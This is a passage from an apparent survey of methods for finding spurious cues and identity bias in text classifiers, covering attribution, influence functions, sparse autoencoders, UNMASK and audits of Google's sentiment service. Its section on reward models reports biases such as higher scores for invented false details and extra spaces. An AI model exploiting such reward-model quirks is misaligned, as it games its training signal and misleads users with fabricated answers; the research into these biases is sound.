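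Templates can help separate these causes because they keep the rest of the sentence the same. Borkan and colleagues found that the first version of Perspective had a strong bias against gay people in both templates and real comments, which is good evidence that the words themselves raised the scores. The bias in real text was also among the strongest for comments about black people, but on templates the word "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99. It raised the scores of harmless template sentences, with an average equality gap of 0.26, but rarely enough to put them above toxic ones. Much of the bias in real comments about black people therefore probably came from the rest of the text, from the labels, or from an effect of the word that appears only in some contexts.

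## Evidence from inside the model

Error rates can show that a classifier handles comments about one group badly, but not which words it used. To find those words, researchers with access to the model's weights can calculate how much each word contributed to a score, trace a prediction back to training examples, or examine the model's intermediate calculations. These methods sometimes reveal cues that nobody thought to test.

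### Crediting a score to individual words

Attribution methods estimate how much each word in a text contributes to the classifier's output. Many use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The gradient alone can mislead when a score is close to its maximum. If a comment has a toxicity score of 0.998, a slight change to any word hardly moves the score, so even the word responsible for the high score can have a gradient near zero.

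Integrated gradients, a method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline *x*′, an input that carries no information, and changes it step by step into the real input *x*. The credit for input *i* is

credit*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × the average gradient for input *i* along the way.

The credits add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the text's score minus the baseline's. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so a word's credit is the sum of the credits for those numbers, as *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) explains.

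An invented word-counting classifier scores the sentence "My neighbour is gay" for toxicity. It starts from a sum of −2, adds 2.5 for "gay", subtracts 0.5 for "neighbour" and ignores the other two words. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum s into a toxicity score. The score is 0.12 with no words and 0.50 with the whole sentence, which leaves a difference of 0.38 to divide between "gay" and "neighbour". In a model this simple, each word's credit is proportional to its weight, so "gay" gets 0.38 × 2.5/2 = 0.48 and "neighbour" gets 0.38 × (−0.5)/2 = −0.10.

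A word's credit can differ from the effect of removing it. Deleting "gay" from this sentence would lower the score by 0.42, although the word's credit is 0.48. The gap can be much larger when the score depends on combinations of words. The inventors of integrated gradients acknowledge that their method does not address such interactions. Suppose that one classifier adds 0.3 to a score for "so" and 0.3 for "gay", while another adds 0.6 only if both words occur. For "That's so gay", integrated gradients credits each word with 0.3 in both classifiers, but only the first classifier would also penalise "My neighbour is gay".

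### Do highlights find a planted word?

Attribution methods can disagree completely about the same word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four of them to a BERT model's prediction for a sentence from a film review. One method gave the name "Eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the model relied on the name would not know which method to trust.

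To find out which methods to trust, researchers planted cues in three text datasets of short film review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. They added copies of real texts with invented tokens inserted, and the tokens determined each copy's label. In the simplest version, one token indicated the first label and another indicated the second. In a harder version, both tokens were present and their order determined the label.

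They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the resulting data. Both models labelled at least 99.7% of texts correctly when only the planted tokens could predict the label. Models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, so the first models must have used the planted tokens. A good attribution method should therefore rank those tokens first. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for the Wikipedia comments.

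| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 100% | 37% | 56% |
| Gradient times input | 41% | 47% | 100% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients | 69% | 47% | 100% | 78% |
| LIME | 100% | 78% | 100% | 66% |

LIME hides random sets of words from the classifier and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. It was the most dependable method for single tokens but often missed one token of a pair. The size of the gradient worked best for BERT, although other researchers had considered it unsuitable because it is never negative, so it can't show which label a word favours.

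The choice of baseline also affected the results. For BERT on full film reviews, integrated gradients ranked the single planted token first 99% of the time when the baseline was the placeholder BERT uses for a hidden word, 59% when it was zeros, and 28% when it was the token that pads short texts.

Natural cues are probably harder to find than planted ones, because a planted token determines the label by itself, while a word such as "gay" only makes one label more likely. Highlighting also works poorly for cues that are not words. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

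### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Influence functions are a technique from statistics that can be used to trace a model's prediction back to its training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to estimate how a neural network's prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once for every example.

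Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the technique to BERT. The influence of training example *i* on a prediction is

influence*ᵢ* = *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *gᵢ*.

Here *gᵢ* is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the model's weights, and *g* is the same gradient for the prediction under study. *H*, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. The influence is positive if fitting the training example better also makes the model more confident in its prediction.

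The theory guarantees accurate estimates only for models much simpler than BERT, so Han and colleagues tested the estimates by removing training examples and retraining. They trained one model on 10,000 film review sentences and another on 10,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest influence lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and hardly changed it for inference. The estimates were therefore good enough to identify examples that affected the model's predictions.

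Influential training examples can reveal a cue that highlighted words would not. The inference model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that most influenced this prediction had nothing to do with managers, but in each pair the two sentences shared many words. The model may have relied on this overlap rather than on who encouraged whom.

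Han and colleagues then measured whether pairs with strong influence, positive or negative, tended to share more words. The tendency was about five times as strong for test pairs from HANS, whose sentences always share their words, as for 50 ordinary pairs. But within HANS it was the same whether or not the model predicted that the first sentence implied the second, so the measure can't show when shared words decide the answer. They write that finding a cue in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

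### When the user does not suspect the cue

A developer who already suspects a cue can pick texts that contain it and check whether the explanation points to it, but one who doesn't may never look at those texts. In the main study of this problem, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used images rather than text. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

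The researchers counted a model as reliant on a cue if adding the cue to other images changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. They compared these models with ones where this happened less than 10% of the time. They then measured how closely each model's heat maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, matched an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

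On hand X-rays with the tag, heat maps from the model that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method. But maps from the comparison model, which did not rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They told only some of the participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

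| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Heat maps and concept scores made people who had not been warned less enthusiastic about the model that relied on an irrelevant cue, but no group rejected it. Among people who had been warned, only the group that saw concept scores rejected the model. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept defined in advance, so they can reveal reliance on a cue only if the list of concepts includes it.

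*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some can reveal unknown cues. Highlights may also be easier to interpret in text than in images, since a highlighted "Muslim" is clearer than a bright patch on an X-ray. But highlighting would probably miss a writing style that, like the blur, runs through the whole input.

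### How training moves words towards insults and praise

Another approach examines how training changes a model's representation of a word. Words with related meanings tend to have similar representations. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares a word's nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar representations, before and after a pretrained model is trained on labelled examples. Its first example is "performances", a neutral word that a classifier might associate with praise after training on phrases like "stunning performances".

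The researchers selected Amazon reviews so that "book" was correlated with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones, and website comments so that "people" was correlated with toxicity. They then trained RoBERTa on each set.

| Word | Some neighbours before training | Some neighbours after training |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | disappointing, flawed, wasted |
| book | store, library, craft | perfect, greatly, remarkable |
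| people | women, things, citizens | idiots, stupidity, coward |

To measure this, they defined a word's spurious score as how much training changes the average probability of one of the two labels among the word's 100 nearest neighbours. The score for "movie" was 67.4 percentage points with the biased reviews and 0.09 with an unbiased sample. "Film" means the same thing but was not part of the planted correlation, and its score was 0.03 both times. For "people", the scores were 28.7 and 2.8.

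The movement coincided with errors. RoBERTa correctly labelled 95.7% of reviews that followed the training pattern, but only 53.3% of those in a harder set where every review contained "book" or "movie". When the researchers penalised large changes to the pretrained weights, accuracy on the harder set rose to 91.3% and the score for "movie" fell to 4.8. This supports the idea that the movement causes the errors but does not prove it, because the penalty also restricts everything else the model learns.

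The same thing happened without any planted correlation. After training on toxicity labels, the neighbours of "gay" included insults and the names of other groups. "Canada" moved from near "Spain" and "Australia" to near "hypocrisy" and "stupid". "Canada" had the highest spurious score of any word in that dataset, though few testers would have listed it as an identity term.

Three people judged whether each high-scoring word was related to the label. In the toxicity data, at least two of them called 50% of the top ten words spurious, and 43% of the top 50. For short film review sentences, the figures were 60% and 53%. The words judged spurious for film reviews included "not", although a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes.

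### Sparse autoencoders

A classifier may respond to something more general than a word, such as any sign that a person is a woman. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it processes. Each number is a neuron's output, and a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so examining neurons one by one seldom reveals what the model has detected.

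A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into parts that are easier to interpret. It rewrites the hidden state *x* as

*x* = *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *ε*,

where *b* is a constant, each *v* is a fixed pattern called a feature, each *f* is the strength of that feature in this hidden state, and *ε* is whatever remains unexplained. Training rewards the autoencoder for keeping *ε* small and penalises it for the total strength of the features it uses. As a result, only a few of its many thousands of features are active at once.

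For example, at the word "she" in a nurse's biography, one feature might have a strength of 3.1, another 1.4 and almost all the rest zero. The autoencoder does not label its features, so researchers interpret the first one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly. If these texts are full of female pronouns, the researchers label it a female pronoun feature.

### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

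In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to find and remove a gender cue. They took only the biographies of male professors and female nurses from *Bias in Bios*, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

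They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output and found 67 that mattered. After reading the texts that activated each one, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, many of them related to gender, and set all 55 to zero. They did not need any biographies of female professors or male nurses to do this. The table shows the results on the balanced test set, with the second column giving how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal.

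| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data were still completely biased. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove.

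A critique on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this task is too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are useful (SHIFT is Marks and colleagues' name for their method). Ten of the 55 features come from the very start of the model, where it has processed only individual tokens. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier, without an autoencoder, gave 86.5% on the layer that Marks and colleagues used and 93.7% on an earlier layer.

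The critique is convincing about removing a cue, but less so about finding one. A developer can delete pronouns only after realising that gender is the problem, while Marks and colleagues' procedure produces a list of features for a person to read. A dataset with a well-known gender bias can't show whether the procedure would reveal a less obvious cue.

Later studies have extended the method. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched or slightly exceeded the original method's accuracy on three language models with fewer features and less computing time, but tested this on the same biographies. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features from a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. This reduced its racial and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. Removing features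 chosen for their effect on the output worked best for these stereotypes, while removing features that merely correlated with the bias worked better for stereotypes about education.

### Comparison with simpler probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to check what information they contain. If sparse autoencoders isolate meaningful features, a probe that uses those features should do better than one that uses the hidden states directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 text datasets.

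One study compared a toolkit of five ordinary methods with one that also included sparse autoencoder probes. For each of 113 datasets, it selected the method from each toolkit that did best on validation data and tested it on new texts. A sparse autoencoder probe was chosen for only 14 datasets, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance. The probes also did not help when training examples were scarce or labels were unbalanced, and they had no advantage in a direct comparison on data with deliberately wrong labels.

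The result depends partly on how the methods are compared. Probes using sparse autoencoder features outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both could use only the last token of a text, and on 19.6% when the sparse autoencoder probes could use every token. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that studies with more favourable results selected features and built their baselines differently, so the findings need not contradict each other.

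Accuracy aside, these features can help a developer looking for spurious cues see what a classifier has learned. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, yet it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and those by people in a space, which nobody had listed as a cue. But the researchers also found this cue with an ordinary probe, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that punctuation scored highest.

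Sparse autoencoders still have a practical advantage over ordinary probes, because public databases already contain descriptions of many autoencoder features, while a probe gives only one overall score. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on spurious correlations, so a probe trained to detect "gender" may be detecting something else.

### From a suspected cue to a test

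Descriptions of features can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature that a language model had described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. Another, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it responded to the English words rather than the idea.

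Removing a feature and seeing the output change is stronger evidence than highlighting, because it shows that the model uses that feature. It does not show which words in a text activate the feature, so researchers still have to edit the text. To test the full stop, they could add or delete it at the end of a text and check whether the classifier's prediction of who wrote it changes.

The representation of "Canada" has moved close to that of "stupid", but finding out whether this affects the toxicity scores would require replacing "Canada" with "Spain" or "Australia" in real comments. If the scores stay the same, the classifier does not treat "Canada" differently from those countries in these comments.

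## Automated searches for cues nobody has named

Tests that start from a list of words would miss an unexpected cue such as "Canada", so researchers have tried to automate the search. A program can easily list the words that correlate with a label, but it also has to identify which of them should not affect the prediction. Counting how often words occur in positive reviews is not enough to separate "wonderful", which expresses an opinion, from "Spielberg", which does not.

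### Comparing words in similar contexts

Wang and Culotta trained a classifier to sort words by whether they should affect a text classifier's output. They started with four datasets of short texts: sentences from film reviews, Kindle reviews and online comments, and whole tweets. For each dataset, they trained a word-counting model and took the 270 to 366 words with the largest weights, since a large weight in such a model means that the word affects the output.

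One automated search looked for near-matches already in the data. For each sentence containing a given word, the program took up to five words on either side and searched for the most similar context around a different word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. A positive phrase about Spielberg's direction matched a positive phrase about the direction of someone called Kevin.

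The estimated effect of a word is

effect = (1/*N*) Σ (*y* − *y*\*),

where *N* is the number of sentences with the word, *y* is the label of each sentence (1 for positive, −1 for negative) and *y*\* is the label of its match. Suppose that "refreshing" and "Spielberg" each occur in four sentences, all positive. If three of the four matches for "refreshing" are negative, its effect is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.5. If only one match for "Spielberg" is negative, its effect is 0.5, although both words have the same correlation with the label.

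Good matches do not always exist, so Wang and Culotta gave the word classifier other information, such as how similar the matched contexts were. They also needed examples of spurious and genuine words, which two people labelled by hand. They labelled 264 words for film reviews and 219 for Kindle reviews, but only 113 for toxic comments and 117 for toxic tweets.

The word classifier made many mistakes, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the dataset. But labels from one dataset were also useful for another. For Kindle reviews, a word classifier trained on words from film reviews scored 0.70, slightly better than one trained on Kindle words.

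The gendered words "boy" and "girl" were among the five words in Kindle reviews that the classifier rated most likely to be spurious, and the version trained on film reviews also picked out "mother". For toxic comments, the top five included "intelligence" and "lifetime" but no identity terms.

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original models, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On sentences that went against a spurious correlation, such as negative ones containing "Spielberg", the models' AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. On sentences that fitted the correlation, it fell by about 20 points. Sentences of this second kind were more common, so performance on the two groups together gradually declined.

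### Sentences with several sentiment words

The estimated effect of a genuine cue can be misleadingly small. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This movie is excellent and marvelous". A close match would replace "excellent" but keep "marvelous", so it would probably still be positive, and "excellent" would appear to have no effect.

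They measured this in the Kindle reviews, with labels of 0 and 1. When the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547. When the rest had three more positive words than negative ones, the average fell to 0.239. The effect of negative words shrank in the same way, from −0.493 to −0.207. A method that treats every word with a small effect as spurious could therefore discard genuine words that tend to occur in enthusiastic reviews.

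This is a bigger problem for methods that rank words by effect alone. Wang and Culotta's classifier also used the similarity of the matches, and for film reviews similarity had a larger weight than effect (1.3 compared with 0.8).

Cheng and colleagues propose using the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead, which measure how likely the label is to change when someone removes or adds the word. With hand-labelled words, the share of flagged words that were spurious rose from 31.5% to 46.1% on film reviews and from 55.3% to 63.2% on toxic comments, but without them it fell from 42.1% to 28.9% on toxic comments.

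On Kindle reviews, none of the methods scored above 45.4%. People had judged 54% of the labelled Kindle words to be spurious, so picking at random from those words would have done better. The new measures also require each word to push the label in only one direction, but "not" can push it in either.

### Comparing datasets

A second dataset can replace hand-labelled words in separating spurious cues from genuine ones. For example, "good" helps to classify reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" helps only with films. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) ranked words by how much weight BERT's attention mechanism gave them, kept those that ranked much higher on one dataset than on another, and replaced each with synonyms to see whether accuracy fell.

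The synonyms were needed because some words that do express an opinion are also specific to one subject, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. In a review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. For film reviews, people judged 2% of the top 50 words spurious after the first step, 4% after the second and 32% after the third. For kitchen products, they judged all 50 spurious by the second step, many of them brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart.

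The method also found gendered words in a classifier that distinguished surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Six of its top ten words were gendered, including "she" and "mrs." This was an easy test, because the dataset's creators had removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians to encourage reliance on gender.

A spurious cue will look genuine if it predicts the label in both datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that datasets collected in the same way often share spurious correlations. Negation is correlated with contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI, and identity terms are probably correlated with toxicity in most collections of comments.

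### How UNMASK works

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, needs neither hand-labelled words nor a second dataset. The language model GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern in Python code as a rule that is true or false for any text. One rule checks whether the second sentence of a pair contains "never", "no", "not" or any of 18 similar words.

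Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites those that do not. For MNLI, 172 working rules remained from 625 proposals after the program removed near-duplicates.

Running the rules on the data is more reliable than asking a language model which correlations it sees. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) planted correlations in 10,000 texts and asked a language model to find them in ten batches. The model generally found each correlation in at least one batch but missed it in others.

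UNMASK next splits the examples into parts of 70% and 30%. To pass, a pattern must be associated with a label in the larger part, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and the association must hold up in the smaller part. This removes many of the chance associations that come from testing hundreds of rules. UNMASK then ranks the remaining patterns by the strength of the association, how common the pattern is among texts with the label, and how often texts with the pattern have the label, and keeps the top ten.

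After searching the data alone, UNMASK runs the classifier on examples that have the pattern but a different label, such as sentence pairs that contain "not" but don't contradict each other. If the classifier predicts "contradiction" more often for these than for pairs without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the main test.

In that test, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. In one original pair, the first sentence said that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may have the form of a pagoda, and the second said that neither kind may, because no one knows this style of construction. GPT-4o changed the second sentence to say that the temples cannot have that form because the style is unknown, which still contradicts the first. The rule then confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B classifies the relation between the sentences without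 being given the correct label.

The last step compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit:

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text).

The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if its probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The language models for a full run on MNLI cost about $10.

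### Cues in natural language inference

By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table shows six of the ten.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall for BERT, in points | Models that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implied | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
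| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

The evidence that both models ignore the pattern in the last row is weak. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for the pattern in the row above, where the test did detect an effect. Only 27 edited pairs were available for the last row, and with so few, the test would detect an effect of the size measured only about a third of the time.

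Earlier research had already identified most of the patterns, which supports the method's accuracy but is weaker evidence that it can find new cues. GPT-4o's training data may have included discussions of word overlap and negation. The instructions also gave word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a rule could check.

### Identity groups in toxic comments

For CivilComments, UNMASK selected ten rules from 1,695 proposals. Six of the rules contain identity terms, and they cover six of the eight groups that annotators had marked in the data: Christians, Muslims, other religions, black people, white people and LGBTQ people. The search did not use those annotations.

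UNMASK missed the other two groups, men and women. One likely reason is that gendered words are more weakly associated with toxicity than, for example, words for gay people. A search that keeps only the ten highest-scoring patterns can easily leave out a weaker one. A developer who tested only the patterns on UNMASK's list would not have checked for gender bias.

After the edits, BERT's probability that a comment was toxic fell by 43 to 52 points for the rules with identity terms, and by 67 points for a rule about insults such as "idiot". The edits removed cues jointly, so these figures overstate the effect of any single cue. A toxicity classifier should respond to insults, so the insult rule shows that the search does not find only spurious cues.

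Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to retrain the classifiers. For each rule, they divided the training comments into four groups, by whether the comment matched the rule and whether it was toxic, and drew the same number from each. They retrained only the final layer on these comments. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study that used people's identity labels to form the groups had reached 70.1% with BERT.

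Some of this gain probably has nothing to do with identity terms. When Ravuru and Srivastava formed the groups from the ten words with the highest mutual information with toxicity, all of them insults, BERT still reached 64.8%. Ordinary BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, so its 59.0% reflects toxic comments it missed, not false alarms. Training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments makes a classifier more likely to flag comments of any kind, which would improve results on that group whichever words were used for balancing.

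The advantage of UNMASK's rules also depended on the training method. When BERT was trained alongside a simple model given only the cues, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's rules and 69.3% with the insults. For all eight groups, UNMASK's rules made BERT more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones, compared with the average for three simpler ways of finding cues. One would expect this if the rules had weakened the link between identity terms and toxicity.

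### Why the sentiment result does not rule out gender bias

In each of two collections of film reviews, UNMASK's top ten patterns were lists of words and phrases such as "excellent", "terrible" and "not enough". Thirteen of these 20 patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.7 points on full reviews and 0.3 points on single sentences.

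The edits had to preserve the writer's opinion, which probably explains why the BERT sentiment classifier did not rely on "terrible". If a review no longer calls a film terrible but still makes clear that it was bad, BERT can use the rest of the review. The test therefore shows that BERT did not need these particular words.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the result to confirm that sentiment models use evidence relevant to the task instead of surface patterns. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only sentiment words. The experiment provides no evidence about whether names, identity words or gender terms such as "my daughter" and "my son" change a score.

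The ranking makes such an omission likely because sentiment words have the strongest associations with sentiment labels and push weaker cues off the list. "Horror" and "romantic" were also missing from the top ten, although Kaushik and colleagues had found that a word-counting classifier used both to judge film reviews.

UNMASK could also miss a gender bias because it ignores small changes in probability. Most of the significant gender gaps in the 2018 emotion competition were about as small as those changes, though emotion scores and probabilities are not strictly comparable. The sentiment test also used only one training run of one model.

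### Cues in preference data

Automated searches have become popular for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Developers usually train these models on preference data, which consists of people's comparisons of two or more answers to the same prompt. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first part of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a preference benchmark with six types of prompt. They looked for correlations in the data but did not test a reward model.

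| Type of prompt | Pattern in the answer | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | An apology | Better answer | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Better answer | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Worse answer | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Worse answer | 6.1 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Better answer | 2.8 |

Some of these cues may be legitimate. Many safety prompts ask for something harmful, so the right answer is a refusal, which often comes with an apology. Others look accidental. In one part of the benchmark, answers that named one of the school houses in Harry Potter had an odds ratio of 3.6 for being the better answer. For prompts with precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

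Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder to look for cues such as topic and writing style, which simple rules that count words or headings can't detect. They convert each pair of answers into two lists of numbers, subtract one list from the other, and train the autoencoder on the difference. A language model then describes in words each feature the autoencoder learns. Finally, they fit a statistical model of people's choices that adjusts for the length of the answers.

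They applied this to seven datasets. In Chat Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, an answer with headings, lists or bold text was 19 percentage points more likely to win, and a refusal was 31 points less likely. On Reddit, informal language raised the chance of winning by 7 points. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasis on sustainability lowered it by 34 points, an effect that a search limited to countable patterns would probably have missed.

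The features correlate with people's choices, but Movva and colleagues caution that they may not cause those choices. A reward model can still learn these correlations. The researchers also found that annotators in another dataset preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, so a company that mixes the two datasets may be training its model on contradictory preferences.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that led the RewardBench2 ranking at the time. A language model read sample answers with their scores and suggested features that high-scoring answers had in common. The researchers did not tell this model that they were looking for biases, in case it simply suggested well-known ones. Other language models then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counted as a bias if it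 raised the reward but a separate language model, acting as judge, preferred answers without it. The program kept the most promising features, varied them and tested again.

The strangest bias the search found, and one few people would think to test for, was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about political opinions. The search started from a single sample answer with a typing error. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40 on average and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. The search then tried triple spaces, which raised the reward by 0.41, although the judge almost always preferred normal spacing.

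When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model also scored answers with plausible false details 2.52 higher on average than answers without them. The judge preferred the answers with false details in only 15.6% of pairs. Of the 17 biases that reached the final test, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Someone still has to decide what a good answer is, even when the search is automated, because some of the biases are debatable. One was advice to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory was causing distress, which many people would consider helpful.

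*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. It also reports newly found biases related to the order of the answers and the writing styles of particular language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that began with 50 pairs of answers and found six likely biases in one reward model, including preferences for redundant detail and for polished or prestigious language.

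### Edits that change more than the cue

In any test that rewrites texts, the language model that removes one pattern may also change something else. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy reduced this risk by asking for minimal edits and using language models from three companies. An effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from unintended changes that one model tends to make.

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's edits for Ravuru and Srivastava. The edits removed the pattern in 98 cases and preserved the correct label in 94. Five of the 50 inference edits changed the correct label, typically by weakening the wording, such as replacing "never" with "rarely". Even a few such edits can noticeably change the average result. If BERT's probability of a contradiction rightly fell by 70 points in one edit out of ten and stayed the same in the others, the average would fall by 7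 points, about as much as for some patterns in the MNLI table. All five label changes were borderline, so the real effect is probably smaller.

This objection is weaker for the three patterns that only BERT relied on, because both models classified the same edited pairs. If the edits had changed the correct labels, RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have changed its predictions too.

An edit can also change too little. In the example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". UNMASK recorded the negation as removed because the rule's list of negative words includes "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that treats "cannot" as a sign of contradiction would barely change its prediction, so the test would underestimate how much it relies on negation.

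## Audits of commercial and deployed systems

Many classifiers that affect the public belong to companies that publish neither the training data nor the model's weights. Outsiders can still run a black-box audit, in which they send texts to the system and record the scores. Such an audit can show that a word changes the score or that error rates differ between groups, but auditors can usually only guess at the cause of a bias.

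### Google's sentiment service

Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reported an early example, which a journalist found by chance while trying out Google's Cloud Natural Language service. The service scores sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). It scored "I'm Christian" as positive, "I'm a Sikh" as more positive and "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. It also gave negative scores to statements about being homosexual or a gay black woman, and a neutral score to one about being a dog. It consistently scored people's names and words for gender as neutral.

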